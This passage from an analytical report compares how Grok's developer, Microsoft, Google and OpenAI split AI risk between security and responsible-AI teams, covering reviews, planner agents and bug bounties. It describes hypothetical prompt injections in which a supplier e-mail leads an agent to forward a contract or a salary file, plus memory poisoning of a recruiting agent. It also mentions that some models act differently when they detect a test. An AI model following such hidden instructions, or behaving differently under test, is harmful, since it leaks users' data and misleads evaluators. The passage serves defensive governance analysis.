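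The numbers are a reason to make that decision early. If a filter had stopped 99% of the 1.8 million images reported by the Times and users had not changed their behavior, about 18,000 would still have appeared in nine days, or 2,000 a day. Users probably would have changed their behavior, so the number could have been higher. Barring Grok's account from posting edited pictures of real people would have removed this route to a public audience, though people could still have made pictures elsewhere and posted them themselves.

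Each view also affects who gets the blame. When xAI speaks of "bad actors" and sues a user, it treats the images as attacks on its product. Most American state laws take a similar approach. Of the 63 that Ding and colleagues read, the great majority target individuals who make, request or share the images, and only five explicitly target technology companies or tools. Newer rules put more of the duty on suppliers. A Minnesota law passed in May 2026 forbids the owner of a website or app from letting people use it to "nudify" a picture, and the EU's ban also targets the tools. The users who asked for these pictures are still responsible, but xAI could have prevented many of the pictures without identifying any user.

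The stronger argument is therefore that responsible-AI staff should decide what to offer before launch, and security staff should test whether users can bypass the resulting limits and keep monitoring after release. A company that leaves misuse to its security team alone may end up securing a feature it should never have offered. Without security staff, the responsible-AI team may adopt a sensible rule that users on a Telegram channel find a way around within a day.

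Whoever owns the decision needs authority over every place where people can use the model. In January, xAI restricted Grok's account on X, but free users could still reach the same model through its website and app. The owner also needs enough staff. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. A team that small could have written the misuse statement in an afternoon but would have had little chance of policing the feature once millions of people were using it.

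## How Microsoft divides the work between security and responsible-AI teams

At Microsoft, responsible-AI staff set rules for what a product may do and review the most sensitive products before release, while security staff look for ways to break products and respond to attacks. This is roughly the division that the Grok case supports. Product teams assess many of the risks themselves, and the company's AI Red Team tests for both security and responsible-AI failures. The fullest public description is the company's own account, the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

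### Who does what

| Group | Main role |
|---|---|
| Responsible AI Council | Oversees the program in quarterly meetings led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott |
| Office of Responsible AI | Reviews sensitive uses of AI, restricts some uses and gives early guidance on new capabilities |
| Division leaders and champions | Put policy into practice; the champions work inside product groups |
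| Product teams | Identify risks, test for them and build safeguards |
| AI Red Team | Deliberately tries to make new, high-impact systems fail |
| Security organization | Sets rules for secure development, watches for attacks and investigates reported flaws |

The council consists of corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business. Some of them are presumably responsible for building or selling the products whose risks they oversee, so the council can enforce its decisions but also has a reason to avoid expensive ones. Responsible-AI leaders also report regularly to a committee of the board.

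Security staff follow their own rules, the Security Development Lifecycle, but they have worked with the responsible-AI teams for years. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), written on behalf of a working group of AETHER, Microsoft's internal AI ethics committee, gave security reviewers guidance on machine learning. More recently, Microsoft updated both the Security Development Lifecycle and the Responsible AI Standard with threat-modeling methods for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on these methods, which cover problems such as memory poisoning, in which someone plants false information that an agent later recalls, and agents gaining extra permissions. Security analysts would recognize most of these problems, so in this case the responsible-AI rules borrowed from security.

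### The old Standard and the new one

The Responsible AI Standard is Microsoft's internal rulebook for AI products. Its 2022 version had 17 goals, which appear in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) under six headings: accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness. Only one goal was about security, and it required teams to comply with the company's separate security policy wherever that policy applied.

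In the year to mid-2026, Microsoft replaced this structure. The new Standard has a chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and, for the first time, a chapter for other companies' AI applications that it deploys. The split resembles the AI Act's distinction between providers and deployers. The developer chapter has separate requirements for models, platforms that customers build on, and finished applications. Core requirements apply to everything in each layer, and scenario requirements apply in particular cases, such as agents or chatbots that people may become emotionally attached to.

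Microsoft can now add a scenario without rewriting the Standard. Since 2023, it had been supplementing the 2022 version with separate rules and guidance for generative AI. The underlying principles and the three criteria for special review remain. Microsoft's description of the new structure doesn't address each of the 17 old goals, so it is unclear which ones it kept.

### The impact assessment and who signs it

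Under the 2022 Standard, every AI system needed an impact assessment. In Microsoft's template, the team first describes the system and its intended uses. For each use, it lists the stakeholders and the possible benefits and harms to each, and considers which demographic groups the system might serve badly. It also describes how complex the task is and what role people will play. Later sections cover predictable failures, misuse and data. The team then gathers all the harms into one table with ideas for reducing them.

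In the accompanying guide, Microsoft uses the example of an invented system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in the hospital. Allocating beds is an intended use. If an insurer refused to pay for a stay longer than the prediction, that would be an "unsupported use", one that the team can foresee but hasn't designed or tested for. If hospital staff hacked the system to change nurses' shifts, that would be misuse. Microsoft's idea of misuse includes break-ins as well as honest mistakes, so a team can find a security threat while doing an impact assessment. But the template has no diagram of data flows or trust boundaries that the team could use to look for break-ins systematically.

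At minimum, sign-off requires the team's product manager to verify that the assessment is complete and the team to get any approvals its part of the company requires before development begins. Reviewers confirm that people with different expertise contributed. The template lists engineers, designers and data scientists as examples, but not security staff or anyone the system will affect. The team must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

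Microsoft's Sensitive Use review, which brings in the Office of Responsible AI, is a stronger check on harmful products than a product manager who wants to ship on time.

### Sensitive Use reviews

A team must report a system to the Office of Responsible AI if a foreseeable use or misuse could have any of these effects:

- a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, such as access to credit, work, housing or healthcare
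- significant physical or psychological injury
- a restriction or violation of someone's human rights

The résumé-screening tool would need a review because it affects employment. Grok's image editing would have needed one because a foreseeable misuse could cause psychological injury, even though most edits are harmless. Both would need a review whether or not anyone breaks a security control.

The triggers don't cover every serious security problem, however. If an assistant leaked a manufacturer's secret designs, the company could lose a lot of money without anyone losing a job, getting hurt or being denied a right. The security rules would have to cover that risk.

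From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases (about nine a week) and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features (about 48 a week). The totals may overlap, since some generative products need both reviews. The Office has received more than 1,900 Sensitive Use submissions since 2019, nearly a quarter of them in that year. Nearly 30% of the year's Sensitive Use cases were systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare or the life sciences.

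For generative AI, employees answer a short set of factual questions, and software assigns requirements based on their answers. As with Canada's questionnaire, a team that answers carelessly could get too little scrutiny. Microsoft has added quality checks to reduce this risk, but it doesn't report how often the checks change a team's classification.

### Copilot Cowork under review

Copilot Cowork is an agent that works inside a customer's Microsoft 365 account. A user describes a task, and Cowork can send e-mails with attachments, schedule meetings and manage calendars. Microsoft says Cowork qualified for a Sensitive Use review because of its "agentic capabilities", which are not among the three triggers. The Office may have decided that an agent with access to someone's e-mail could meet one of them, or it may also review systems that fall outside its published criteria.

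The Sensitive Uses team worked with the AI Red Team to identify the main risks. The examples below are invented, but the risks and safeguards come from Microsoft.

| Risk | Example | Relevant safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak (getting a model to ignore its rules) | A user persuades Cowork to write a threat by calling it fiction | Guardrails against harmful requests |
| Cross-prompt injection (hidden instructions in outside material) | A supplier's e-mail tells Cowork to forward a confidential contract | Cowork treats outside data with caution and flags suspicious instructions |
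| Harmful content | A user openly asks for an abusive message to a colleague | Cowork refuses |
| Poor accuracy or robustness | Cowork invites the wrong Anna to a private meeting | The user approves the invitation before it goes out |

Security and responsible-AI work are most closely connected at the approval step. Approval can stop both the stolen contract and the mistaken invitation if the user looks at what Cowork is about to send. A security engineer can make sure that the approval box appears and that an attacker can't bypass it. Responsible-AI staff usually study overreliance, including whether a user still reads the tenth box of the morning.

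However, Cowork doesn't ask again if the user gave permission in the original instructions. For example, a manager might tell it to answer all the morning's supplier e-mails and attach whatever they request. If one e-mail contains a hidden request for a salary spreadsheet, Cowork might treat it as part of the job. Cowork can use only files that its user can open, but that doesn't help if the manager can open that spreadsheet. The defense would then depend on Cowork recognizing the hidden instruction.

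Cowork also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance or to profile people by protected characteristics, a safeguard that has little to do with attackers. A manager may be allowed to open the e-mails Cowork would use, so access controls alone wouldn't prevent such an evaluation. This harm doesn't clearly fit any of the four risks Microsoft lists, which suggests that the reviewers considered more than those four.

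The product team tested Cowork against the listed risks and, according to Microsoft, found "a higher degree of resistance". Microsoft doesn't give a number or a baseline, so the result is hard to interpret. The company released Cowork to a limited group in late March 2026 and more widely in June, to find problems in real use before most customers had the agent.

The same kind of review can require quite different expertise. Copilot Health answers medical questions using people's health records and data from their wearable devices. Its two main risks could arise without an attacker. The service might rely on poor sources or fail to ask for an important fact. In Microsoft's example, someone complains of a sore calf without mentioning a recent long-haul flight. More than 250 clinicians helped evaluate the service, along with members of the public.

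### Safety and security failures in agents

Microsoft (2025) describes AI red teaming as probing both the safety and the security of generative AI. In April 2025 the AI Red Team published a list of the ways agents fail, divided into safety and security failures. The team started with failures it had found in Microsoft's own agents, then had the Office of Responsible AI, the Microsoft Security Response Center and other groups review the list. It also interviewed practitioners outside the company.

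In Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*, a security failure is a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, such as when an attacker changes what an agent is trying to do. A safety failure affects the responsible use of AI and often harms users or society, such as when an agent serves some users worse than others without being told to. The taxonomy also separates failures new to agents, such as those in communication between several agents, from older ones that agents make more likely or more serious, such as bias and false statements. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories after another year of testing.

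Separating safety from security helps assign work, but one event can be a failure of both. For example, if a recruiting agent remembers earlier conversations, an attacker could plant a false memory that applicants from one university usually lie. This is a security failure because it compromises the integrity of the agent's memory, and a safety failure because honest applicants from that university lose interviews.

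Microsoft's suggested defenses include checking every update to the memory and limiting which parts of the system can reach it. These would help keep the attacker out but wouldn't identify the applicants the agent has already rejected. If the agent had instead learned the same prejudice from old hiring decisions, protecting its memory wouldn't correct it. The security and responsible-AI teams therefore need to share the case before either knows what caused the rejections.

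### Two planning agents and a handoff

Microsoft also publishes a pair of AI agents that connect a security review to a responsible-AI review. They belong to HVE Core, an open-source library for users of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. *HVE Core* (2026) advises readers to treat the library as a source of patterns and learning, since its workflows may change substantially. The library is not Microsoft's mandatory internal process, but the agents are a detailed public example of how its engineers think the two reviews could fit together.

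The Security Planner agent comes first. Microsoft's *Phase Reference* for the agent says that it asks about the project and checks whether the project contains AI. It then sorts the components into seven groups, including data, web pages and identity, and matches each group to security standards. Next it uses STRIDE to look for threats in each group, rates them by likelihood and impact, and turns them into tasks for developers.

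If the Security Planner found AI at the start, it ends by recommending the second agent, the RAI Planner. For the résumé tool, it would pass on a list of AI components, including the language model that scores applicants, and suggest a scope and depth for the next review. If the Security Planner had found 12 threats, the RAI Planner would number its own from 13, which makes it easier to track both sets together.

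Microsoft's pages differ on how much of the threat list the RAI Planner receives. The Security Planner's *Handoff Pipeline* says the RAI Planner receives the identifiers of threats that involve AI. The RAI Planner's page of the same title mentions only the number of threats. The RAI Planner's *Phase Reference* lists the whole threat catalog as an input. The whole catalog would be the most useful, since a reviewer could then ask whom each attack would hurt.

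Information flows less easily from the RAI Planner to the security plan, which the planner can read but can't change. If the planner found that a recruiter could use the résumé archive to track down a former partner, it could create a task for developers. Microsoft's *RAI Planning* also mentions an option to send findings back. But nothing automatically adds the recruiter to the security plan as a possible adversary.

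### How deep the second review goes

Before choosing a depth, the RAI Planner checks for prohibited uses. It then considers three indicators based on NIST's seven trustworthiness characteristics. One covers safety and reliability, another covers rights, fairness and privacy, and the last combines security with explainability. The number that apply determines the suggested depth:

- none: Basic
- one: Standard
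- two or three: Comprehensive

This rule counts kinds of risk but ignores how severe they are. Suppose a model stops a factory press whenever it detects a hand. It runs offline, uses no personal data and is easy to explain, but someone could lose a hand if it fails. It might activate only the safety indicator and get a Standard review. A chatbot that recommends novels might activate two indicators and so get a Comprehensive review, because it stores people's reading habits and an attacker could manipulate it.

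The rule would work better if one sufficiently severe risk triggered the deepest review. Users can add their own indicators and the suggested depth isn't binding, so a careful team could correct the result, but a team that trusts the suggestion may not.

### An optional step

The larger weakness is that a user can stop after finishing the security plan. Microsoft calls the handoff "a recommendation, not an automatic dispatch", and the user has to start the RAI Planner in a new chat. That makes sense for an open-source library, whose maintainers can't require anyone to do a review. But a team with a deadline and a long list of security tasks may well skip the responsible-AI review, just as some data scientists in the study by Nahar and colleagues ignored the responsible-AI resources available to them.

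The project's records could hide the omission. According to Microsoft's description of the phases, the Security Planner marks the RAI Planner as "dispatched" when it presents its recommendation. If the user then closed the window, a manager who checked only that entry would think the second review had begun. Microsoft's *Security Planning* adds to the confusion by saying that this phase dispatches the RAI Planner. A better record would change only when the second review was complete.

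The handoff also depends on whether the project contains AI. Microsoft's *Security Architect Guide* recommends the RAI Planner for any project with AI components and advises against it for systems with none. Under that rule, the C2PA standard would get only a security review. But several of its worst harms, such as distrust of genuine videos from people with old phones, involve neither an attacker nor AI.

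### Bias as a threat

In Microsoft's *Why RAI Planning?*, the company presents the second agent as a way to find harm that a system can cause "even when working correctly". The RAI Planner's threat analysis, however, mostly returns to attacks. It uses seven categories:

| Category | Does it need someone hostile? |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Usually |
| Model evasion, or inputs designed to cause a wrong classification | Yes |
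| Prompt injection | Yes |
| Output manipulation | Usually |
| Privacy leakage | Often, but a model can also reveal data by accident |
| Misuse escalation, or using the system's capabilities for harm | Usually |
| Bias amplification | No |

Calling bias amplification a threat helps in practice because it then gets a number, a rating and a place in the developers' task list, where they prioritize it alongside threats such as stolen passwords. But Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template* also has a column for each threat's STRIDE type, and bias amplification doesn't fit neatly into any of the STRIDE types.

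STRIDE has no category for the résumé tool marking down people who were ill. An analyst recording that harm can leave the column blank or pick the nearest wrong category, probably tampering. A developer who sees "tampering" might then protect the training data from changes, which would preserve the old hiring decisions that caused the bias.

Other parts of the template make that mistake less likely. Its suggested controls for fairness include bias testing, balanced training data, monitoring and retraining. The simplest fix would be adding "no adversary" as an option in the STRIDE column. A later version of the library seems to move closer to STRIDE instead. In Microsoft's *RAI Standards Skill*, the main references for this phase are an "AI STRIDE overlay" and NIST's Measure function.

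The seven categories also leave out ordinary error. Copilot Health could give bad advice about the sore calf without any attacker, bias, leak or misuse. The problem could still come up earlier, when the RAI Planner maps each component against NIST's characteristics, which include "valid and reliable". But the later impact assessment examines controls for threats already on the list, so a harm that was never listed as a threat could easily get less attention there.

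### A score that may no longer exist

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether the RAI Planner produces a score. According to the planner's *Handoff Pipeline* page and the assessment template, it rates five aspects of the assessment from 1 to 5. A total of 20 to 25 means "Approved", 15 to 19 means "Conditional", and anything lower requires more work. The planner's *Phase Reference* describes six aspects and replaces numeric scores with written observations. Microsoft most likely revised some pages and not others, but a team that relied on the score wouldn't know whether to expect one.

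There is a good reason to drop it. The score measures the quality of the assessment more than the danger of the system, and a high mark in one area can hide a low one in another:

| Aspect | Possible score |
|---|---|
| Clear scope | 5 |
| Quality of risk identification | 5 |
| Adequacy of controls | 1 |
| Sufficiency of evidence | 5 |
| Plans for future work | 5 |
| Total | 21 |

This system would be "Approved" even with the lowest possible mark for its controls. Microsoft could instead automatically fail any system with a very low mark for controls, as its design review already does for overreliance. Written observations involve no arithmetic, but they also give a manager no automatic reason to stop a release.

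### Activity, results and criticism

Most of the numbers in Microsoft's transparency report measure activity. The AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, 50% more than the year before, and 99% of employees completed a conduct course that includes responsible AI. These figures show that Microsoft puts a good deal of effort into the work, but they don't show that fewer people came to harm. The number of Sensitive Use reviews could rise because teams report risks more reliably or because Microsoft releases more AI.

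Microsoft publishes review totals but not the number of products it changed, delayed or refused, which would show whether the reviews affect decisions. To provide evidence about harm, it would need to publish outcomes, such as how many messages per million Cowork sends by mistake, or how often a hidden instruction succeeds before and after a new safeguard.

Pre-release test results are closer to such evidence, but Microsoft's own researchers have found serious weaknesses in widely used red-teaming measures and in the practice of having one AI system judge another. They also found that some models behave differently when they detect a test. Good test results may therefore be weak evidence of what users will experience.

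In March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its entire Ethics & Society team, whose head had introduced Harms Modeling. The Office of Responsible AI remained, and Microsoft said its overall investment in the area was growing. But a former employee told Platformer that product staff often didn't know how to apply the Office's principles, and that the Ethics & Society team had shown them how. The champions in product groups now have a similar job, though Microsoft's figures don't show whether they do it as well.

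A year later, CNBC reported that a Microsoft engineer, Shane Jones, had found that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualized pictures. He had raised the problem internally, but Microsoft kept the product available. Jones then wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board, asking for an independent review of how the company handled reports of responsible-AI incidents. His complaint was about how Microsoft responds after someone finds a harm, which a review before release can't settle. In its 2026 report, Microsoft says it has updated its whistleblower policy and process to address AI concerns, but doesn't say how many employees have used them or what changed as a result.

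## Who receives reports of flaws: rules at Microsoft, Google and OpenAI

Shane Jones worked at Microsoft, but many of the people who find flaws in AI products are outsiders. When one of them reports a flaw to a company, the company's published rules determine who reads the report, whether anyone rates the problem and whether the finder earns anything. The rules also distinguish security flaws from other kinds of harm, and Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each make that distinction differently.

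### Microsoft's ratings and its content list

Outsiders send reports to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates security flaws in the company's products. Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems* describes how the Center sorts reports about AI.

The severity rating of a security vulnerability depends on what an attacker could do. A prompt injection that can make an assistant send out another user's data is rated "critical" if that user doesn't have to do anything, and "important", one level lower, if the user has to click something first. For attacks that extract information through the model itself, the rating depends on how confidential the information is. Reconstructing records from training data is rated "important" if the data is confidential and "low" if it is public.

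Microsoft handles harmful output separately, as a "content-related issue". Its list has 11 categories, including self-harm, hate speech, election integrity, help with chemical or nuclear weapons, and fairness, which covers biased outcomes and worse service for a demographic group. The Center classifies these reports as in scope or out of scope for investigation, "without severity ratings". It considers how much detail the model gave, whether the information was already available, and how the user interacted with the model. It can't accept reports of child sexual abuse material and sends people to other channels.

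A string of insults can therefore receive the same label as instructions for making a nerve agent. Staff presumably deal with the report about the nerve agent first, but the classification doesn't require them to.

The list also leaves out some unintentional errors. It covers false information created "with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding", so bad advice from Copilot Health about a sore calf wouldn't clearly qualify. The fairness category doesn't require intent. Microsoft says the list isn't exhaustive and that it can classify other problems at its discretion.

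Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, from August 2023, described only security flaws. If a manipulated answer affected only the person who had manipulated it, the problem was out of scope, and Microsoft asked people to use the product's own feedback channel. Anyone who found wrong answers had to show that a change to a valid input consistently caused errors and affected security, so the rules didn't cover a biased ranking.

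The 2023 rule described the user as "the attacker". That term fits someone who tricks a chatbot into swearing at him, but not a depressed teenager who asks for help and gets a dangerous answer. Under the current classification, that answer can be in scope as a self-harm issue.

Microsoft has also narrowed its definition of a security flaw. In 2023 it counted extracting a system prompt (the hidden instructions a company gives its model) as a type of vulnerability, but it no longer does. However, the Center now considers some harms that break no security control.

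### What the Center received in 2025

In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft says the Center received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025 and escalated more than 600 of them, roughly 5%, to full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft doesn't say whether all 11,000 concerned AI, so these figures don't give a rejection rate for AI reports.

| Group | Microsoft's categories | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
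| STRIDE types | Information disclosure (21.3%), spoofing (7.8%), elevation of privilege (5.6%), tampering (2.1%), denial of service (0.6%), repudiation (0.1%) | 37.5% |
| Other security categories | Remote code execution (5.0%), defense in depth (2.7%), security feature bypass (1.9%) | 9.6% |
| Harm from AI | AI-derived harm | 13.0% |
| No confirmed problem | Not a vulnerability (28.0%), not a safety harm (7.4%), could not reproduce (4.5%) | 39.9% |

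The six STRIDE types together account for nearly three times as many cases as AI-derived harm.

Microsoft's text links these percentages to the escalated cases, but the exact number isn't in the chart or its endnotes. The smallest percentage is 0.1%, for repudiation. One case rounds to 0.1% only if there were at least 667 cases in total, so either "more than 600" means 667 or more, or the chart covers a larger set. With 667 cases, about 87 would be AI-derived harm and about 250 would fall under STRIDE. In an endnote, Microsoft calls the data "inherently noisy" and the results "directional rather than precise".

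Despite the gap, the Center may be no more skeptical of harm reports than of security reports. If it labeled unsuccessful harm reports "not a safety harm" and unsuccessful security reports "not a vulnerability", it confirmed about 64% of the harm reports and 63% of the security reports, excluding cases it couldn't reproduce. Microsoft doesn't define the labels, so this is a guess. But outsiders clearly do write to the Center about harm. Of the three subjects Microsoft lists as most frequent, two are on its content list, malicious use and weapons of mass destruction. The other is command injection.

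The figures also don't show that security flaws hurt more people than biased or dangerous output does. Each report counts as one case, whether the problem affects nobody or a million people. The number of reports also depends on who is looking. Security researchers know the Center exists, have the skills to test products and may earn a bounty, a payment for reporting a flaw. *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers, an average of about $36,000 each. An applicant whom a biased tool ranks too low sees only a rejection and has no evidence of a flaw to report.

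Google's experience shows how much the number of reports depends on recruiting experts to look for flaws. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, an invitation-only event on AI, held in Tokyo in April 2025, produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. Six months later, Google put its total rewards for AI flaws at just over $430,000. If that total includes the rewards from Tokyo, most of the money came from one event. The surge was probably due to more experts testing Google's products that month, rather than the products becoming much more dangerous.

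### Google's reward program

Google also separates harmful content from security flaws, but it sends reports of each to a different place. Its AI rules began in a program for abuse reports, to which Google (2023) added a list of the AI problems that would and wouldn't qualify.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. A security vulnerability is a loophole that needs fixing, whereas an abuse risk is often inherent in a feature that people want. In Google's example, a social network lets users import their contacts to see which friends have joined. A spammer could use the same feature to build a large database of users, so the remedy is to limit lookups rather than remove the feature.

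Google based rewards for abuse reports on probability and impact. A report rated high on both could earn up to $13,337, while one rated low on both earned only public credit. Impact included privacy violations, financial loss, other harm to users and the number of people at risk. Google was therefore already paying for reports of some harms that involved no break-in.

In October 2025 Google moved the AI rules into a separate program, which pays most for reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data. The maximum for these attacks is $20,000 for flagship products, such as the Gemini apps and AI features in Search, and $15,000 for standard ones, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Reports of attacks that steal sensitive data from either group of products can earn up to $15,000. An outstanding report can earn up to $30,000, according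 to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

The prompt injection that SecurityWeek lists among the exclusions must be the kind where people manipulate the model only in their own session. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes two other kinds that qualify. In one, hidden instructions get Google Home to unlock a door. In the other, they get an assistant to summarize someone's e-mail and send the summary to the attacker.

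Google directs reports of jailbreaks, false answers and other content problems to the feedback function inside each product, where they earn no reward. Its announcement doesn't mention biased output, which would most likely count as a content problem too.

### OpenAI's two bounties

OpenAI has separate public bounties for security and safety. It launched the safety bounty in March 2026 for problems that pose a meaningful risk of abuse or harm but don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). Staff from both programs sort the reports and can move them from one program to the other.

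The safety bounty is mostly about adversaries. It covers attackers who hijack a user's agent, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways to evade account bans. It also covers harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the finder can show plausible and material harm. A flaw that gives someone access beyond their permissions belongs in the security bounty. The top safety award is $7,500, for reporting a severe problem that occurs consistently and including clear steps to fix it, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

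OpenAI treats jailbreaks as out of scope, but it sometimes runs private campaigns on particular dangers. For its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), it invited researchers to look for a single prompt that would get ChatGPT Agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks. OpenAI may also pay for an unlisted flaw if the flaw leads directly to user harm and there is a specific way to fix it. OpenAI doesn't mention bias.

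A prompt injection qualifies only if it works at least half the time. This rule saves staff from investigating results that may never recur, but the success rate is a poor measure of damage. If an attacker sends 10,000 people an injection that works 10% of the time, it succeeds against about 1,000 of them.

The 50% threshold is also difficult to check with a few attempts. An injection that works 40% of the time has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten attempts. With 100 attempts, the chance of reaching the threshold falls to about 3%. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many attempts a researcher should make.

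### Three reports under three sets of rules

Suppose Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each sell an assistant that reads e-mail, ranks job applicants and answers questions, and that a researcher sends each company the same three reports.

In the first report, hidden text in an e-mail makes the assistant send the attacker a summary of the user's inbox. The attack works eight times out of ten when the user asks about the day's messages.

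The report on biased ranking uses 200 pairs of résumés, each pair identical except for the applicant's name. The assistant ranks the man higher in 116 pairs and the woman higher in 84. If it had no preference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 3% of the time.

In the remaining report, a woman tells the assistant that she is recovering from an eating disorder, and it gives her a plan for eating less. She hadn't asked for one or tried to get around its rules.

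| Report | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen e-mail | Security vulnerability, probably "important" because the user has to do something first | Reward program, up to $15,000 in a flagship or standard product | Safety bounty, up to $7,500 |
| Biased ranking | Content issue under fairness, with no severity rating | Probably product feedback, with no reward | No listed category, but possible case by case |
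| Harmful answer | Content issue under self-harm, with no severity rating | Product feedback, with no reward | Probably out of scope, unless the researcher shows direct harm and a specific fix |

None of the companies guarantees a rating or reward for a report of the biased ranking. This seems odd compared with the hidden-text attack on the résumé-screening tool. Google's earlier abuse rules covered attacks of that kind because they included injections into tools whose output decides something that directly affects a victim. A woman who loses an interview because the model prefers men's names is also directly affected, but she has no attack to report.

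### Reasons for separate channels

The main argument for separation is that the problems need different fixes. An engineer could stop the e-mail theft by making the assistant ask before it sends anything, then test the change the same day. The biased ranking may require retraining the model and checking it again for other groups, since a correction can create new biases, as Amsterdam found. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) give a version of this argument for Google in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. They say in-product feedback records the context and model version, which the company's AI safety teams need to diagnose a problem and plan long-term training across the whole model.

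The reports also need different experts. Google told people who reported abuse that security engineers would read their submissions. A security engineer can confirm that the e-mail left the inbox, but judging the résumé test requires some knowledge of statistics and employment law, and judging the eating plan requires a clinician.

Harmful output can also be difficult to reproduce. A model may give the woman a dangerous plan one day and sensible advice the next, and the company may update it soon after. Establishing bias takes more than one pair of résumés, while a single demonstration is usually enough to show that an attacker can read someone else's e-mail.

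Finally, bad answers are easy to collect. If Google paid for every false statement by Gemini, people could use other models to find thousands a day. Security programs already have trouble with the volume of reports. *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source program after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. That program is separate from the one for AI products. Also in October 2026, Microsoft introduced "Complete" and "Not Complete" assessments for reports across its bounty programs (Microsoft, 2026).

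These are good reasons to send reports to different people, but weaker reasons to leave harms without a severity rating, a reward or a deadline.

### What reports of harm lack

Companies could rate harms at least roughly. The raters in the Farsight experiment hardly agreed on severity, which is a reason for caution, but they were scoring imagined harms. Staff who assess a report can look at the actual output and ask how many people use the product. Google's abuse grid shows that a company can base payments on probability and impact even when nobody has broken into a system.

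The reproducibility argument is also weaker than it seems, because OpenAI already accepts a prompt injection that fails half the time. It could set a statistical standard for bias too, such as a minimum number of résumé pairs and a maximum probability that the result is due to chance.

Without rewards, fewer researchers will test for bias. Preparing 200 pairs of résumés for such a test could easily take longer than writing a malicious e-mail to test security. If few reports arrive, managers may conclude that bias is rare and see little reason to hire people who can investigate it.

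The difference in deadlines comes more from custom than from the companies' rules. Security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, which puts pressure on the company regardless of its own rules. No equally settled custom exists for biased output.

In-product feedback also misses people who are harmed but may not use the product. The rejected applicant never sees the ranking, and a woman whose photograph Grok altered may not have an account on X. Feedback also usually concerns one answer, while the evidence of bias is a pattern across 200 pairs. Google's argument about recording the context therefore works well for the eating plan but poorly for the ranking.

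Microsoft has the best arrangement of the three companies for receiving reports of harm, because a researcher can send all three findings to the same team. It has also written response plans for 13 topics, so that the Center, product groups and lawyers follow the same process during an AI incident. But teams that share a process still need a way to decide which harms to deal with first.

### Proposals for shared reporting

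*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the methods of security reporting to other flaws in general-purpose AI. It recommends a standard report form and rules of conduct for researchers. It also calls on companies to accept reports of a broad range of flaws and give researchers legal protection. It recommends shared infrastructure to pass reports to everyone affected, partly because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

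A standard form would help the researcher report the biased ranking. The researcher could record the model version, the number of pairs, the results and the people at risk, and the company could send the form to its responsible-AI team. If an employer had bought the tool from a vendor that built it on OpenAI's model, all three organizations might need the report. Without a shared system, the researcher has to find the right contact at each organization, and the employer may not have anyone assigned to receive such reports.

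Researchers who test for bias need legal protection more than the usual bounty rules suggest. Google's abuse rules limit researchers to targeting their own accounts. In the stolen e-mail case, a researcher can comply by setting up two accounts and attacking one from the other. But to test a hiring system that an employer already uses, she would have to submit invented applications, which could violate the website's terms and waste recruiters' time. A company could let her use a copy of the system, or limit how many applications she may submit.

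Sharing also carries risks that vary with the flaw. If several companies receive a working jailbreak before any of them has a defense, someone may leak it. Sharing the résumé results is much safer, since nobody can use them to break into a system.

A broad program would also attract more invalid reports. A standard form could filter out some of them by requiring the number of attempts, though an AI model that invents a flaw can just as easily fill in the form. Companies could limit the problem further by paying only for demonstrated patterns, not single bad answers. The 200 pairs of résumés would then qualify for payment, while a screenshot of one strange ranking would go to product feedback.

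## Meta's product risk reviews and surveys of who owns AI risk

Bounties and feedback forms help only once people are using a product, so someone inside the company has to decide before release whether a change is safe enough to launch. At Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, human reviewers made most of these decisions until 2025, when the company began shifting the decisions to an automated system and to product teams.

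### From human approval to instant decisions

NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) draws on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees. The employees said a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required Meta to review products for privacy. Reviewers also considered harm to society, such as whether a change could hurt minors or spread misleading or toxic content. A product team couldn't release an update to billions of users until the reviewers approved it.

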